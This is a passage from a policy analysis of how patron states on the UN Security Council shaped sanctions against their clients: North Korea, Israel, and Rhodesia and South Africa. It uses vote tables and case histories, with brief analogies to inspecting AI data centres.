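North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, changed China and Russia's position. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which restricted arms sales, created a sanctions committee and ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. In 2009, after a second test, the Council added a panel of experts. By December 2017 it had adopted ten sanctions resolutions, all unanimously, in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches.

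China and Russia had their own reasons to oppose a nuclear North Korea. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes, so each newcomer weakens an advantage they share. North Korean weapons could also lead Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to consider building their own. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzya, told the Council in September 2017 that Russia did not accept North Korea's claim to be a nuclear-weapon state.

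China and Russia also feared a war. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, warned at the same meeting that if North Korea did not stop, "we will act to stop it ourselves", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017). China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, hoped that the United States would not try to overthrow the North Korean government, hasten Korean reunification or send troops north of the 38th parallel. As with Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, supporting pressure through the Council gave the patrons an alternative to American military action. It also let them influence how severe the pressure would be.

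### The oil embargo that became a cap

North Korea held its sixth and largest nuclear test on 3 September 2017. Three days later the United States had drafted a resolution that would have cut off all oil to North Korea. The Council adopted a much weaker text, resolution 2375, on 11 September. The Associated Press (2017) reported that American and Chinese negotiators had settled the final wording the night before.

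The following comparison draws on the American text on North Korea (the DPRK), *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017), and on a clause-by-clause analysis by the advocacy group Human Rights Voices.

| Subject | American draft, 6 September | Resolution 2375, 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Total ban | Each supplier limited to its deliveries over the previous 12 months |
| Refined oil products | Total ban | Cap of 500,000 barrels for the rest of 2017, then 2 million a year |
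| Natural gas liquids | Total ban | Total ban |
| Textile exports | Ban | Ban |
| Ships suspected of smuggling | Forced inspection of listed ships on the high seas | Inspection only if the flag state consents |
| Assets abroad | Freeze on Kim Jong Un, the ruling party and the government | Freeze on one official and three party bodies |
| Workers abroad | No new permits, expulsion of those sending money to the government | No new permits, existing contracts exempt, no expulsion |

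The United States may have asked for a total embargo to get a cap, so the table probably overstates what Washington gave up to avoid a veto. The pattern of changes is still informative. Negotiators kept the ban on textile exports, which would reduce North Korea's income, but removed or softened the clauses that could have brought down the government, frozen its leader's money or led to a clash at sea.

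China and Russia also protected their own business interests. The resolution banned joint ventures with North Korea but exempted existing Chinese hydroelectric projects there. It also exempted a port and railway at Rajin that Russia used to export its own coal. The American draft would have removed the exemption for coal shipped through Rajin.

Even so, the resolution was severe. Haley expected it to cut supplies of petrol, diesel and heavy fuel oil by almost half, while Japan's ambassador estimated that total oil imports would fall by about 30 per cent. A month earlier the Council had banned exports of coal, North Korea's largest source of foreign income, as the law firm Steptoe noted. Haley said the bans together covered 90 per cent of the country's exports.

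Some of the concessions lasted only three months. After North Korea fired a new long-range missile in November, the Council adopted resolution 2397 in December, which cut the annual cap on refined petroleum products from 2 million barrels to 500,000 and required every state to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. China and Russia accepted a stricter rule on workers than the one negotiators had dropped in September.

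### How the patrons enforced the rules they had approved

Sanctions on North Korea depend heavily on China and Russia, its only neighbours apart from South Korea. China is by far its largest trading partner. Either patron could weaken the measures without a Security Council vote by failing to stop trade at its own border.

The panel of experts reported that North Korea had exceeded the refined oil cap every year since 2018. Many North Korean workers also stayed abroad after the 2019 deadline for their return. In its last report, in March 2024, the panel estimated that there were more than 100,000 of them in about 40 countries.

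The panel's reports on Chinese companies and officials irritated China, according to *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024), an analysis by the International Crisis Group. The panel always included one expert each from the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea. Diplomats had long suspected that some of these experts took guidance from their governments. The Chinese and Russian experts routinely challenged their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report, which was unusual.

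China and Russia had meanwhile begun to argue for sanctions relief. In October 2021 China circulated a draft resolution that would have eased some sanctions on humanitarian grounds. The draft did not win enough support, and the 2017 sanctions stayed in force.

### The promise in resolution 2397

In December 2017, China and Russia voted for Resolution 2397, under which the Council "will take action" to further restrict North Korea's oil supplies if it tests another nuclear weapon or a missile of intercontinental range. North Korea announced a halt to long-range tests in 2018, then resumed them in 2022.

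The United States drafted a resolution to carry out the warning. An early version would have halved the limits on oil. The version put to a vote on 26 May 2022 would have cut them by a quarter, to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined products a year. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it, the first time any permanent member had vetoed sanctions over North Korea's weapons.

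China and Russia explained their vetoes in June 2022, at the first General Assembly debate held under the new rule on vetoes. They blamed the United States for rising tensions and called for dialogue instead of further sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *China and Russia defend North Korea vetoes at UN* (2022). Their case had some force, since sanctions had not stopped North Korea's weapons programme and the country had received no UN sanctions relief during its four-year pause in long-range tests. But both governments had known in 2017 that sanctions might fail, and they had agreed then that the response to another test would be to reduce North Korea's oil supply.

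Resolution 2397 was a binding decision, so it arguably obliged China and Russia to support some further cut. But the text set no amount or deadline, and no body can overturn a veto for breaking an earlier promise. Russia had used the same gap over Syria's chemical weapons. If resolution 2397 had lowered the caps automatically after a launch, China and Russia would have needed a new resolution to stop the cut, and the United States could have vetoed it. But China and Russia might then have refused to vote for resolution 2397.

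### Russia ends the panel of experts

After Russia invaded Ukraine, North Korea became useful to it as a supplier of ammunition. The shipments began in September 2023 and breached an arms embargo that Russia had helped to impose. By March 2024, North Korea had sent more than 10,000 containers of munitions and equipment, according to *Russia’s Veto* (2024), a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS. The panel was investigating this trade, and its final report that month described Russian ships that had carried the cargo.

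Negotiations on renewing the panel's mandate began in late February 2024. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire each year unless the Council renewed them, while China wanted to drop the panel's midterm report, have the sanctions committee approve reports before they went to the Council, and hold fewer Council meetings on North Korea. Because the committee decides by consensus, the approval requirement would have given China and Russia a veto over the panel's findings.

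The sanctions have no end date. If they had needed renewal every year, Russia alone could have ended all of them with one veto. The United States refused to accept an annual deadline, but it offered to keep the midterm report confidential, hold fewer meetings and have the Council review the sanctions within about a year.

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The panel stopped work on 30 April, having produced twenty reports in fifteen years.

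Nebenzya argued that the panel had been "reduced to playing into the hands of Western approaches" and spread biased information (Davenport, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, 2024). Russia also said that the sanctions had failed and placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States replied in a joint statement that Russia was trying to silence independent investigations of its own violations. Howell also concluded in *Russia's veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea* (2024) that Russia wanted to escape scrutiny, noting that it had begun supplying North Korea with oil directly.

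The evidence favours the critics. Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2022, just after invading Ukraine, and again in March 2023. It complained about the panel in 2023 and tried to narrow its work, so its hostility began before the arms trade, but it did not use its veto until the panel was investigating Russia itself. The charge of bias is also hard to reconcile with the panel's membership, which included a Russian expert. In its last report, the panel acknowledged that the scale of the arms trade was difficult to establish, and mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean weapon. The harm that sanctions do to civilians is a serious objection, but closing the panel did not reduce that harm, and the panel had itself drawn attention to the need for humanitarian exemptions.

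In August 2023 Russia had already vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, after the experts there reported on Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. It had also ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria by refusing to renew it. In September 2026 it joined China in blocking the renewal of the Iran panel.

China does not seem to have planned the panel's closure. Green and colleagues found that Russia's demand for an annual deadline surprised Chinese diplomats, who told others that they could not stop a Russian veto. By abstaining, China avoided responsibility for the closure but still benefited from the end of the panel's reports. It then opposed proposals to replace the panel with a body outside the Council.

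Russia's trade with North Korea grew after the veto. The most detailed account is *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of governments that took over part of the panel's work. One member government estimated that Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024. North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles that year and sent more than 11,000 soldiers. In return, Russia provided air defence equipment, as well as data from the missiles' use in Ukraine that helped improve their accuracy. In April 2025, both governments acknowledged the troop deployment.

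North Korea had thus become a supplier for Russia's war as well as Russia's client, so any investigation of its arms exports was also an investigation of Russia. Inspecting a state that hosts AI could likewise mean investigating its patron, if the state's data centres served the patron's companies or armed forces.

### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

After the veto, Western governments considered asking the General Assembly to create a new monitoring body. Japan and South Korea doubted that a solid majority would support it. Many governments saw North Korea as a distant problem and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia over it.

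Eleven states therefore set up their own group, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By late 2026 it had published three reports.

The first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade with Russia. The second, in October, covered computer crime and North Korean IT workers abroad. It found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US government later raised the total for the year to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

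The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, appeared on 16 September 2026. It estimates that North Korea earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025 from workers in at least 17 countries. Between 20,000 and 70,000 were in China, including about 10,000 who had arrived over the previous year. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia, where some built military drones. Russia disguised workers as students by giving them student visas.

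Those wide ranges reflect the team's reliance on public sources and information from its own members. The arms report often attributes a finding only to "an MSMT participating state", so outsiders cannot easily check it. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated that Russian ships had delivered between 4.2 and 5.8 million munitions by March 2025. That would still be an enormous breach of the embargo, but it is well below the figure of 9 million for 2024 alone. The Centre did, however, count fewer types of ammunition.

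The panel worked for the Council and could recommend that the committee sanction people and companies. The Council had urged every state to give the panel information. No state has a comparable reason to answer the MSMT, although the team notified 35 countries before publishing its labour report and included substantive replies. The team also has no Chinese or Russian members to test its findings, which makes it easier for those governments to dismiss them. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), some Council members feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says* reported that North Korea has called the team's work illegal and unconnected to the UN.

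But unlike the panel, the team cannot be ended by a veto, and it can accuse China and Russia without their experts disputing the text. Governments have also acted on its findings. In late October 2026, the team's members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These measures have a narrower reach than a UN listing because they bind only the governments that adopt them and anyone under their jurisdiction.

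### Sanctions still in force

Russia's veto ended only the panel, so all ten sanctions resolutions still bind every UN member, including China and Russia. The sanctions committee also still exists, although it had no chair in August 2026 because of the dispute over committee appointments. On 13 November the UN updated an entry on the committee's sanctions list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

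The legal duty still matters to banks, ports and governments that want to stay within UN rules, but it has less effect on China and Russia, through which most of North Korea's trade passes. In 2024 the committee's records showed deliveries of about 300,000 barrels of refined oil, well within the annual cap. But the Open Source Centre and the BBC estimated from satellite images that North Korean tankers had collected more than a million barrels from a single Russian port between March and October. North Korea's coal exports, banned since 2017, have also recovered with the help of a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to research described in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

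In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, estimated that North Korea had a few dozen nuclear warheads. North Korea built some of them before Russia's 2024 veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions, so the veto cannot explain all of the arsenal's growth. South Korean officials believe the sanctions slowed the programme and gave their country time to strengthen its defences. The Security Council has not tightened the sanctions since December 2017.

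## The United States for Israel, 1972 to 2026

The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on Israel, though it has often condemned Israeli military operations and settlements. The United States, Israel's patron, supported or tolerated many of those condemnations and blocked many other drafts with its veto. Israel has received more American aid than any other country, about $150 billion by early 2022, not adjusted for inflation. The United States could therefore press Israel without going through the Council, and it has sometimes done so.

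### Fifty-two vetoes

The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass. By that rule, the United States had cast 94 vetoes by the end of October 2026, and 52 of them protected Israel, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council meetings* (2025), a list kept by two specialists in Council procedure. Those 52 vetoes, the most recent in September 2025, blocked one amendment and 51 drafts, one of which would have admitted Palestine to the UN. Since the start of 1990, 24 of the 27 American vetoes recorded in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) have concerned Israel.

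Published counts of these vetoes differ. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs gives 45 by mid-December 2023, one fewer than SCProcedure's list supports. Al Jazeera's *A history of the US blocking UN resolutions against Israel* gives at least 53 by May 2021, but the list supports only 44 by then. Some writers also count votes that do not meet the rule. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States voted against a draft urging a halt to hostilities in the Middle East. The Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present* records this as an American veto, but the draft had only four votes in favour and would have failed without the American vote.

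The United States cast the only vote against in all 52 cases, and in 20 of them every other member voted in favour. Russia cast the only vote against in just two of the 18 vetoed drafts on Syria.

Few of the 51 drafts would have enforced anything. Two, both from 1982, asked states to take measures against Israel. One concerned the Golan Heights. The other, a Soviet draft of 6 August, asked all UN members to stop arming Israel until it withdrew from Lebanon, which it had invaded in June. Eleven Council members voted for the Soviet draft and three abstained.

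Two more drafts would have sent outsiders to examine or observe Israel's conduct. The first, in May 1990, proposed a commission after an Israeli gunman killed seven Palestinian workers. The American delegation objected that the text did not address "the real needs of moving the peace process", according to *Appendix A*, a compilation of veto statements. The second, in March 2001, proposed a UN observer force for the West Bank and Gaza. Apart from the Palestinian membership application, the other 46 drafts mainly condemned Israel, demanded that it do or stop something, or set out terms for a settlement, judging by the subjects listed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Vetoes of UN Security Council Resolutions Critical to Israel*.

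The hidden veto may have kept any number of sanctions drafts from a vote, so it does not follow that the United States shielded Israel mainly from criticism. Some of those drafts would have failed even without the hidden veto, because Western European members were also reluctant to punish Israel. Both obstacles were present in the Golan case.

### The Golan Heights, January 1982

Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. On 14 December 1981 its parliament extended Israeli law to the territory, which most governments regarded as annexation. Three days later the Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted resolution 497, which declared the decision void and demanded that Israel reverse it. If Israel refused, the Council would meet by 5 January 1982 "to consider taking appropriate measures".

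Israel did not reverse the decision. It replied that Syria had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that the new law did not rule out negotiations.

On 13 January Jordan, then an elected member, tabled a draft resolution under Articles 39 and 41 of the Charter (UN Security Council, *Jordan*, 1982). It would have required states to stop supplying Israel with weapons and to suspend military, economic, financial and technological assistance. It also included a request that they consider suspending diplomatic relations, and would have set up a committee to monitor implementation.

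Panama and Zaire would not support this text, which left it short of the nine votes it needed, according to *U.S. Vetoes Anti-israel Measure in UN* (1982), a press report in COJS's online archive of Jewish history. According to another report in the archive, observers thought such a defeat would give Israel an unintended victory, since an American vote against the text would not even have counted as a veto. Jordan therefore delayed the vote and rewrote the draft.

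The revision replaced the list of sanctions with a decision that states "should consider applying concrete and effective measures" to nullify the annexation, and should refrain from aiding or cooperating with Israel in any field. It kept the committee and called the annexation an act of aggression. On 20 January the revised draft received nine votes in favour, the minimum for adoption, but the United States vetoed it. France, Ireland, Japan, Panama and the United Kingdom abstained.

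The debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *2329th Meeting* (1982), shows how the expected veto affected the text. Zaire's representative accepted that the call for sanctions was legitimate, but he was wary of proposing a measure "whose fate is predictable" and voted for the weaker version. The Soviet ambassador, Oleg Troyanovsky, thought that version inadequate and supported it only because nothing stronger was possible. Ireland's Noel Dorr condemned the annexation but found the draft sweeping and imprecise. He had wanted it to clearly oblige all states not to recognise Israel's claim, and he believed such a text could have kept the Council united.

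The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, called the draft "an aberration, even a perversion" of the Council's purpose and said it would aggravate the conflict. She told the Council that her government did not approve of the annexation and did not even believe one had occurred. The second remark may have been a legal point, since resolution 497 had declared the Israeli law void. Syria's ambassador replied that the United States was protecting aggressors against their victims.

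Ireland understood the measures in the revised draft to be voluntary, so the United States may have vetoed a text that would have imposed no obligations. The finding of aggression and the new committee would still have made later sanctions easier to propose. The United States had voted for a threat against its client, but carrying out the threat required a second decision, which it vetoed. Russia later did the same with resolution 2118 on Syria.

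The General Assembly met in emergency session in February 1982 and called on states to stop aiding Israel and cut off trade and diplomatic relations with it, but it could not require them to. Israel kept its Golan Heights law in force, and in 2019 the United States recognised Israeli sovereignty over the territory.

### Osirak and resolution 487

Seven months before the Golan veto, the United States protected Israel without using its veto. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet loaded with fuel. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had found no diversion of nuclear material.

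Arab governments wanted sanctions, but Kirkpatrick made clear that the United States would not accept them. She negotiated a text with Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, and the Council adopted it on 19 June by 15 votes to none as *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*.

The resolution strongly condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections and said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". It imposed no penalty and set no deadline, and Iraq never received compensation.

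American pressure outside the Council was brief. President Reagan held back a delivery of F-16 fighters, the type Israel had used in the raid, and released them in August.

Paragraph 5 of the resolution called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards", meaning inspections and accounting for nuclear material. The agency already inspected a small research reactor at Soreq, but not the reactor at Dimona, which experts believe produced plutonium for Israeli bombs. Israel has never joined the NPT, so keeping inspectors out of Dimona did not violate the treaty. Syria and North Korea accepted inspections and then broke their agreements. Paragraph 5 asked Israel to take on a new obligation, and the phrase "calls upon" made it doubtful whether Israel was legally bound to comply.

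Israel did not comply. In 1986 the General Assembly expressed deep concern at its refusal and repeated the request in resolution 41/12, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN General Assembly Resolutions* records. The Security Council took no measures to carry out paragraph 5, and the Dimona reactor remains outside inspection. An AI agreement that relied on consent would leave the same gap if a state hosting data centres did not join.

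Members of the IAEA tried to penalize Israel themselves. In September 1981 the agency's general conference suspended technical assistance to Israel, and a year later it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States had no veto in the agency but was its largest contributor, so it could still protect Israel by threatening the agency's budget. It walked out and suspended its participation, then returned in 1983 after receiving assurances that Israel could take part fully.

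The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to build one.

### Six vetoes over Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. By September 2025 the war that followed had killed more than 64,000 people in Gaza, according to local health authorities. Over that period the United States vetoed six draft Security Council resolutions on the war.

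| Date | Sponsor and main demand | For–against–abstaining | Main American objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Brazil: humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | No mention of Israel's right to self-defence; diplomacy needed time |
| 8 Dec 2023 | United Arab Emirates: immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | No condemnation of Hamas; a ceasefire would leave it in power |
| 20 Feb 2024 | Algeria: immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Risk to talks on a truce and hostage release |
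| 20 Nov 2024 | Ten elected members: immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire | 14–1–0 | Ceasefire not conditional on the release of hostages |
| 4 June 2025 | Ten elected members: the same, with an end to restrictions on aid | 14–1–0 | No condemnation of Hamas or demand that it disarm |
| 18 Sept 2025 | Ten elected members: the same, after a finding of famine | 14–1–0 | Hamas, having rejected terms that Israel accepted, was responsible for the war |

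The United Kingdom abstained on the first three drafts and voted for the other three. Russia also abstained on the first. Before the last vote, Denmark's ambassador, Christina Markus Lassen, told the Council that famine in Gaza had been confirmed, not just projected. The American envoy, Morgan Ortagus, answered that the war could end that day if Hamas freed the hostages and laid down its arms, according to *US casts 6th veto at United Nations over war in Gaza* (Nichols, 2025).

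None of the six drafts would have imposed sanctions or an arms embargo. But a Council demand for a permanent ceasefire would have put Israel in open breach if it kept fighting, and would have given other governments a stronger case for measures of their own.

The United States also vetoed a Russian amendment in December 2023 that would have called for a suspension of hostilities, and it vetoed Palestine's membership application in April 2024. During an earlier round of fighting in May 2021, Al Jazeera reported that the United States blocked three joint Council statements in about a week. The veto totals do not include blocked statements.

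### What the United States let through

The United States has sometimes let resolutions critical of Israel pass, particularly when the text matched its own policy. On 23 December 2016 it abstained on resolution 2334, which the Council adopted by 14 votes to none. The resolution declared that Israeli settlements in occupied territory, including East Jerusalem, had no legal validity, and demanded that Israel stop building them. It also called on states to distinguish between Israel and the territories it had occupied since 1967 in their dealings.

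President Obama's government had vetoed a draft on the same subject in February 2011. It agreed that the settlements were illegitimate but argued that a resolution would harden both sides' positions. By the time of the 2016 vote, peace talks had collapsed, settlements had grown and Obama had less than a month left in office. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, said the new text reflected longstanding American policy and also condemned violence and incitement. The change suggests that domestic politics and the state of negotiations mattered as much as the wording.

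Resolution 2334 contained no sanctions, and Israel continued to build settlements. Some governments later acted on the resolution's distinction between Israel and the territories occupied since 1967 by restricting business with settlements. *US opposes Israeli annexation of West Bank* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an American representative criticised such measures but also opposed Israeli annexation of the West Bank.

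The American abstention on resolution 2728 caused a sharper legal dispute. In March 2024 Russia and China vetoed an American draft on Gaza. China objected that the draft did not actually call for a ceasefire, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Three days later, on 25 March, the Security Council adopted resolution 2728, which its elected members had proposed, by 14 votes to none. The resolution demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, leading to a lasting one, and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages.

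American officials called Resolution 2728 non-binding. China's ambassador and a UN spokesman replied that Council resolutions are binding. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a decision can bind them even if it does not rest on Chapter VII. The resolution's failure to invoke Chapter VII therefore did not by itself prove the American case. The court said that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the debate behind it and the Charter provisions it invokes. Resolution 2728 "demands" a ceasefire but does not use the usual verb "decides", so lawyers had real grounds to disagree.

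The argument made little difference in Gaza. Ramadan ended two weeks later without a ceasefire, and the Council had set no penalty for either side's refusal to comply. But calling the text non-binding made it easier for the United States to keep arming Israel without admitting that its client was defying a legal order.

In November 2025, a month after a ceasefire began in Gaza, the United States drafted Resolution 2803, which endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war. The Council adopted it by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza's reconstruction, and authorised an international force to help demilitarise the territory. It also referred to a possible path to Palestinian statehood, despite Israeli objections.

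The text authorized the force to use all necessary measures to carry out its mandate but set no sanctions if Israel failed to withdraw, and it gave Israel a role in deciding the conditions for its own withdrawal. By drafting the plan, the United States could thus protect Israeli interests more precisely than it could with a veto, though it had to accept language on statehood to win votes. Arab News' *West Bank violence overshadows Gaza recovery push at UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Council members heard in a debate that, by July 2026, violence in the West Bank threatened the plan's limited progress.

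### The dispute over one-sided texts

American governments of both parties have argued that the UN singles Israel out and ignores the groups that attack it. In July 2002 the American ambassador, John Negroponte, reportedly told a closed Council meeting that the United States would veto any draft resolution on the conflict unless it condemned terrorism, condemned Hamas, Islamic Jihad and the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigade by name, appealed for a political settlement, and made any call for Israeli withdrawal depend on better security. Diplomats came to call these conditions the Negroponte doctrine. The UN has released no official transcript of the meeting.

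Some evidence supports the complaint. The UN Human Rights Council, a separate body from the Security Council, had condemned Israel in 45 resolutions by 2013, far more than it had adopted on any other state. Several of the vetoed Security Council drafts also criticised Israeli attacks without naming the Palestinian groups whose attacks preceded them. A government could reasonably fear that such a text would encourage those groups, or that Hamas would hold out for more if the Security Council demanded an unconditional ceasefire.

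The United States vetoed Brazil's draft of October 2023, which plainly condemned the Hamas attacks, because it did not mention Israel's right to self-defence. All six Gaza drafts it vetoed called for the release of hostages. Its later objections concerned the timing of negotiations and then the lack of a link between a ceasefire and the release of hostages. Each objection may have been sincere, but together they suggest that better wording would not always have won American consent. A text was more likely to pass when the United States had already decided that it wanted Israel to change course.

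Critics argue that successive administrations used the veto to protect Israel from censure. IPS's *US Casts 45 Vetoes and Counting* (2021) makes this case, describing Israel as a client state that has depended on billions of dollars in American aid and weapons. The voting figures partly support the argument. No close American ally voted against any of the 52 drafts, and allies would probably have opposed at least one if the drafts had been as unbalanced as American diplomats maintained. The allies did often abstain, however, which suggests that they shared some of the doubts.

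The critics leave out American domestic politics, which gives presidents reasons to protect Israel beyond arms sales or regional strategy. They also treat the two governments as closer than they have sometimes been. In September 2025 the United States supported a Council statement condemning Israel's strikes on Qatar, although the statement did not name Israel. Nichols reported that Trump was unhappy about the strikes. A week later his government cast the sixth Gaza veto.

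### Pressure outside the Council

In 1957 the United States showed how much it could do without a Council decision. Israel had invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula in October 1956, in secret agreement with Britain and France. Britain and France vetoed Council drafts, including an American one, that called for Israel to withdraw, and the United States took the matter to the General Assembly. Britain and France pulled out by the end of the year, but Israel kept Gaza and Sharm el-Sheikh, which controls the sea route to Israel's southern port.

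President Eisenhower told Americans in a broadcast on 20 February 1957 that the UN had no choice but to press Israel to leave. His government considered supporting UN sanctions and restricting private American donations and bond purchases, on which the Israeli economy relied. The Senate leaders of both parties opposed sanctions. The United States also backed Israel's right of passage through the strait, and the UN agreed to station troops there. This mixture of threats and assurances led Israel to announce its withdrawal on 1 March, before the Assembly had adopted any sanctions.

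France then supplied most of Israel's advanced weapons. The United States was not yet the patron it later became, and it wanted to keep Arab states from turning to the Soviet Union. As American arms and aid to Israel grew from the 1960s, the United States gained far more leverage but used it more selectively.

After the Golan annexation, the United States suspended a new strategic cooperation agreement with Israel. The Soviet ambassador dismissed this as a staged quarrel, and the suspension did not change Israeli policy. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush delayed $10 billion in loan guarantees because of settlement building. He approved them the following year, after Israeli voters had elected a government that promised to limit settlements. In May 2024 President Biden held up a shipment of heavy bombs over Israel's plans to attack Rafah, in southern Gaza, while most other weapons continued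 to arrive. Israel went ahead with the operation, and President Trump released the bombs in January 2025.

Trump had more success that autumn. On 29 September he announced his Gaza plan with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu at his side, and had Netanyahu telephone Qatar's prime minister to apologise for the strike on Doha. A ceasefire began on 10 October. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to American pressure on Israel, because Qatar, Egypt and Turkey were pressing Hamas and Israel had achieved some of its military aims. But Netanyahu accepted terms he had resisted, only weeks after the United States had vetoed a Council demand for a ceasefire.

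## Western vetoes for South Africa and Southern Rhodesia

According to the UK government's list, 24 of Britain's 30 vetoes concerned South Africa, Namibia or Southern Rhodesia. So did ten of France's 18 and 20 of the United States' 94. South Africa's white government enforced apartheid, a system of racial separation, and occupied neighbouring Namibia. Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony under white minority rule. The Western powers had strong economic reasons to protect South Africa. Yet the Council imposed binding sanctions on South Africa and Southern Rhodesia, the only two countries it sanctioned during the Cold War, according to Security Council Report.

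### Southern Rhodesia

In November 1965 Southern Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to keep the white minority in power. Britain regarded this as a rebellion and asked the UN for measures against Smith's government. Many African governments wanted Britain to use force, but its prime minister, Harold Wilson, had ruled that out, and sanctions were the main alternative he could offer them.

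The Council began with voluntary measures. In September 1966 Wilson promised Commonwealth leaders that he would seek binding sanctions if Smith did not give way by the end of the year. Talks between the two men failed in early December, and on 16 December the Council adopted resolution 232, which banned sales of arms and oil to Rhodesia and purchases of its main exports. These were the first binding sanctions in UN history. In March 1968 Smith's government hanged three men whom the Queen had reprieved, and in May the Council unanimously adopted resolution 253, which extended the sanctions to almost all trade.

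Britain's seven vetoes on Rhodesia did not undo any of this. Britain cast five of them alone, to keep control over the colony's future. The first, in 1963, blocked a draft asking Britain not to transfer further powers to the colony until it had a fully representative government. The other four, between 1970 and 1972, blocked drafts that opposed independence without majority rule, rejected a settlement Britain had negotiated with Smith, or called for a constitutional conference.

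The United States joined Britain in the remaining two vetoes, on drafts that would have penalized other countries. In March 1970 the sponsors condemned Britain for refusing to use force and proposed extending the Rhodesian sanctions to South Africa and to Portugal, which then ruled Mozambique and Angola. The May 1973 draft would have imposed sanctions on South Africa, Mozambique and Angola. It would also have extended Britain's naval blockade of the Mozambican port of Beira to Lourenço Marques, now Maputo.

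Both drafts addressed the main weakness of the sanctions: South Africa and Portugal ignored them, and Rhodesia traded through their territory. Britain and the United States accepted sanctions on Rhodesia but not on South Africa, whose larger economy kept Rhodesia supplied. British and American companies also traded with Rhodesia. From 1971 American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, and a British inquiry reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped oil reach the colony. The Council lifted the sanctions in December 1979, once Smith's side had accepted majority rule after years of guerrilla war.

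### The ten joint vetoes

Between 1974 and 1981 Britain, France and the United States together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia.

| Date | Subject | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 1974 | South Africa | Recommend its expulsion from the UN | 10–3–2 |
| 6 June 1975 | Namibia | Ban arms sales to South Africa | 10–3–2 |
| 19 Oct 1976 | Namibia | Ban arms sales and end military cooperation | 10–3–2 |
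| 31 Oct 1977 | South Africa | Threaten Chapter VII measures if it kept defying the Council | 10–5–0 |
| 31 Oct 1977 | South Africa | Ban arms sales and nuclear cooperation | 10–5–0 |
| 31 Oct 1977 | South Africa | Stop investment, loans and trade credits | 10–5–0 |
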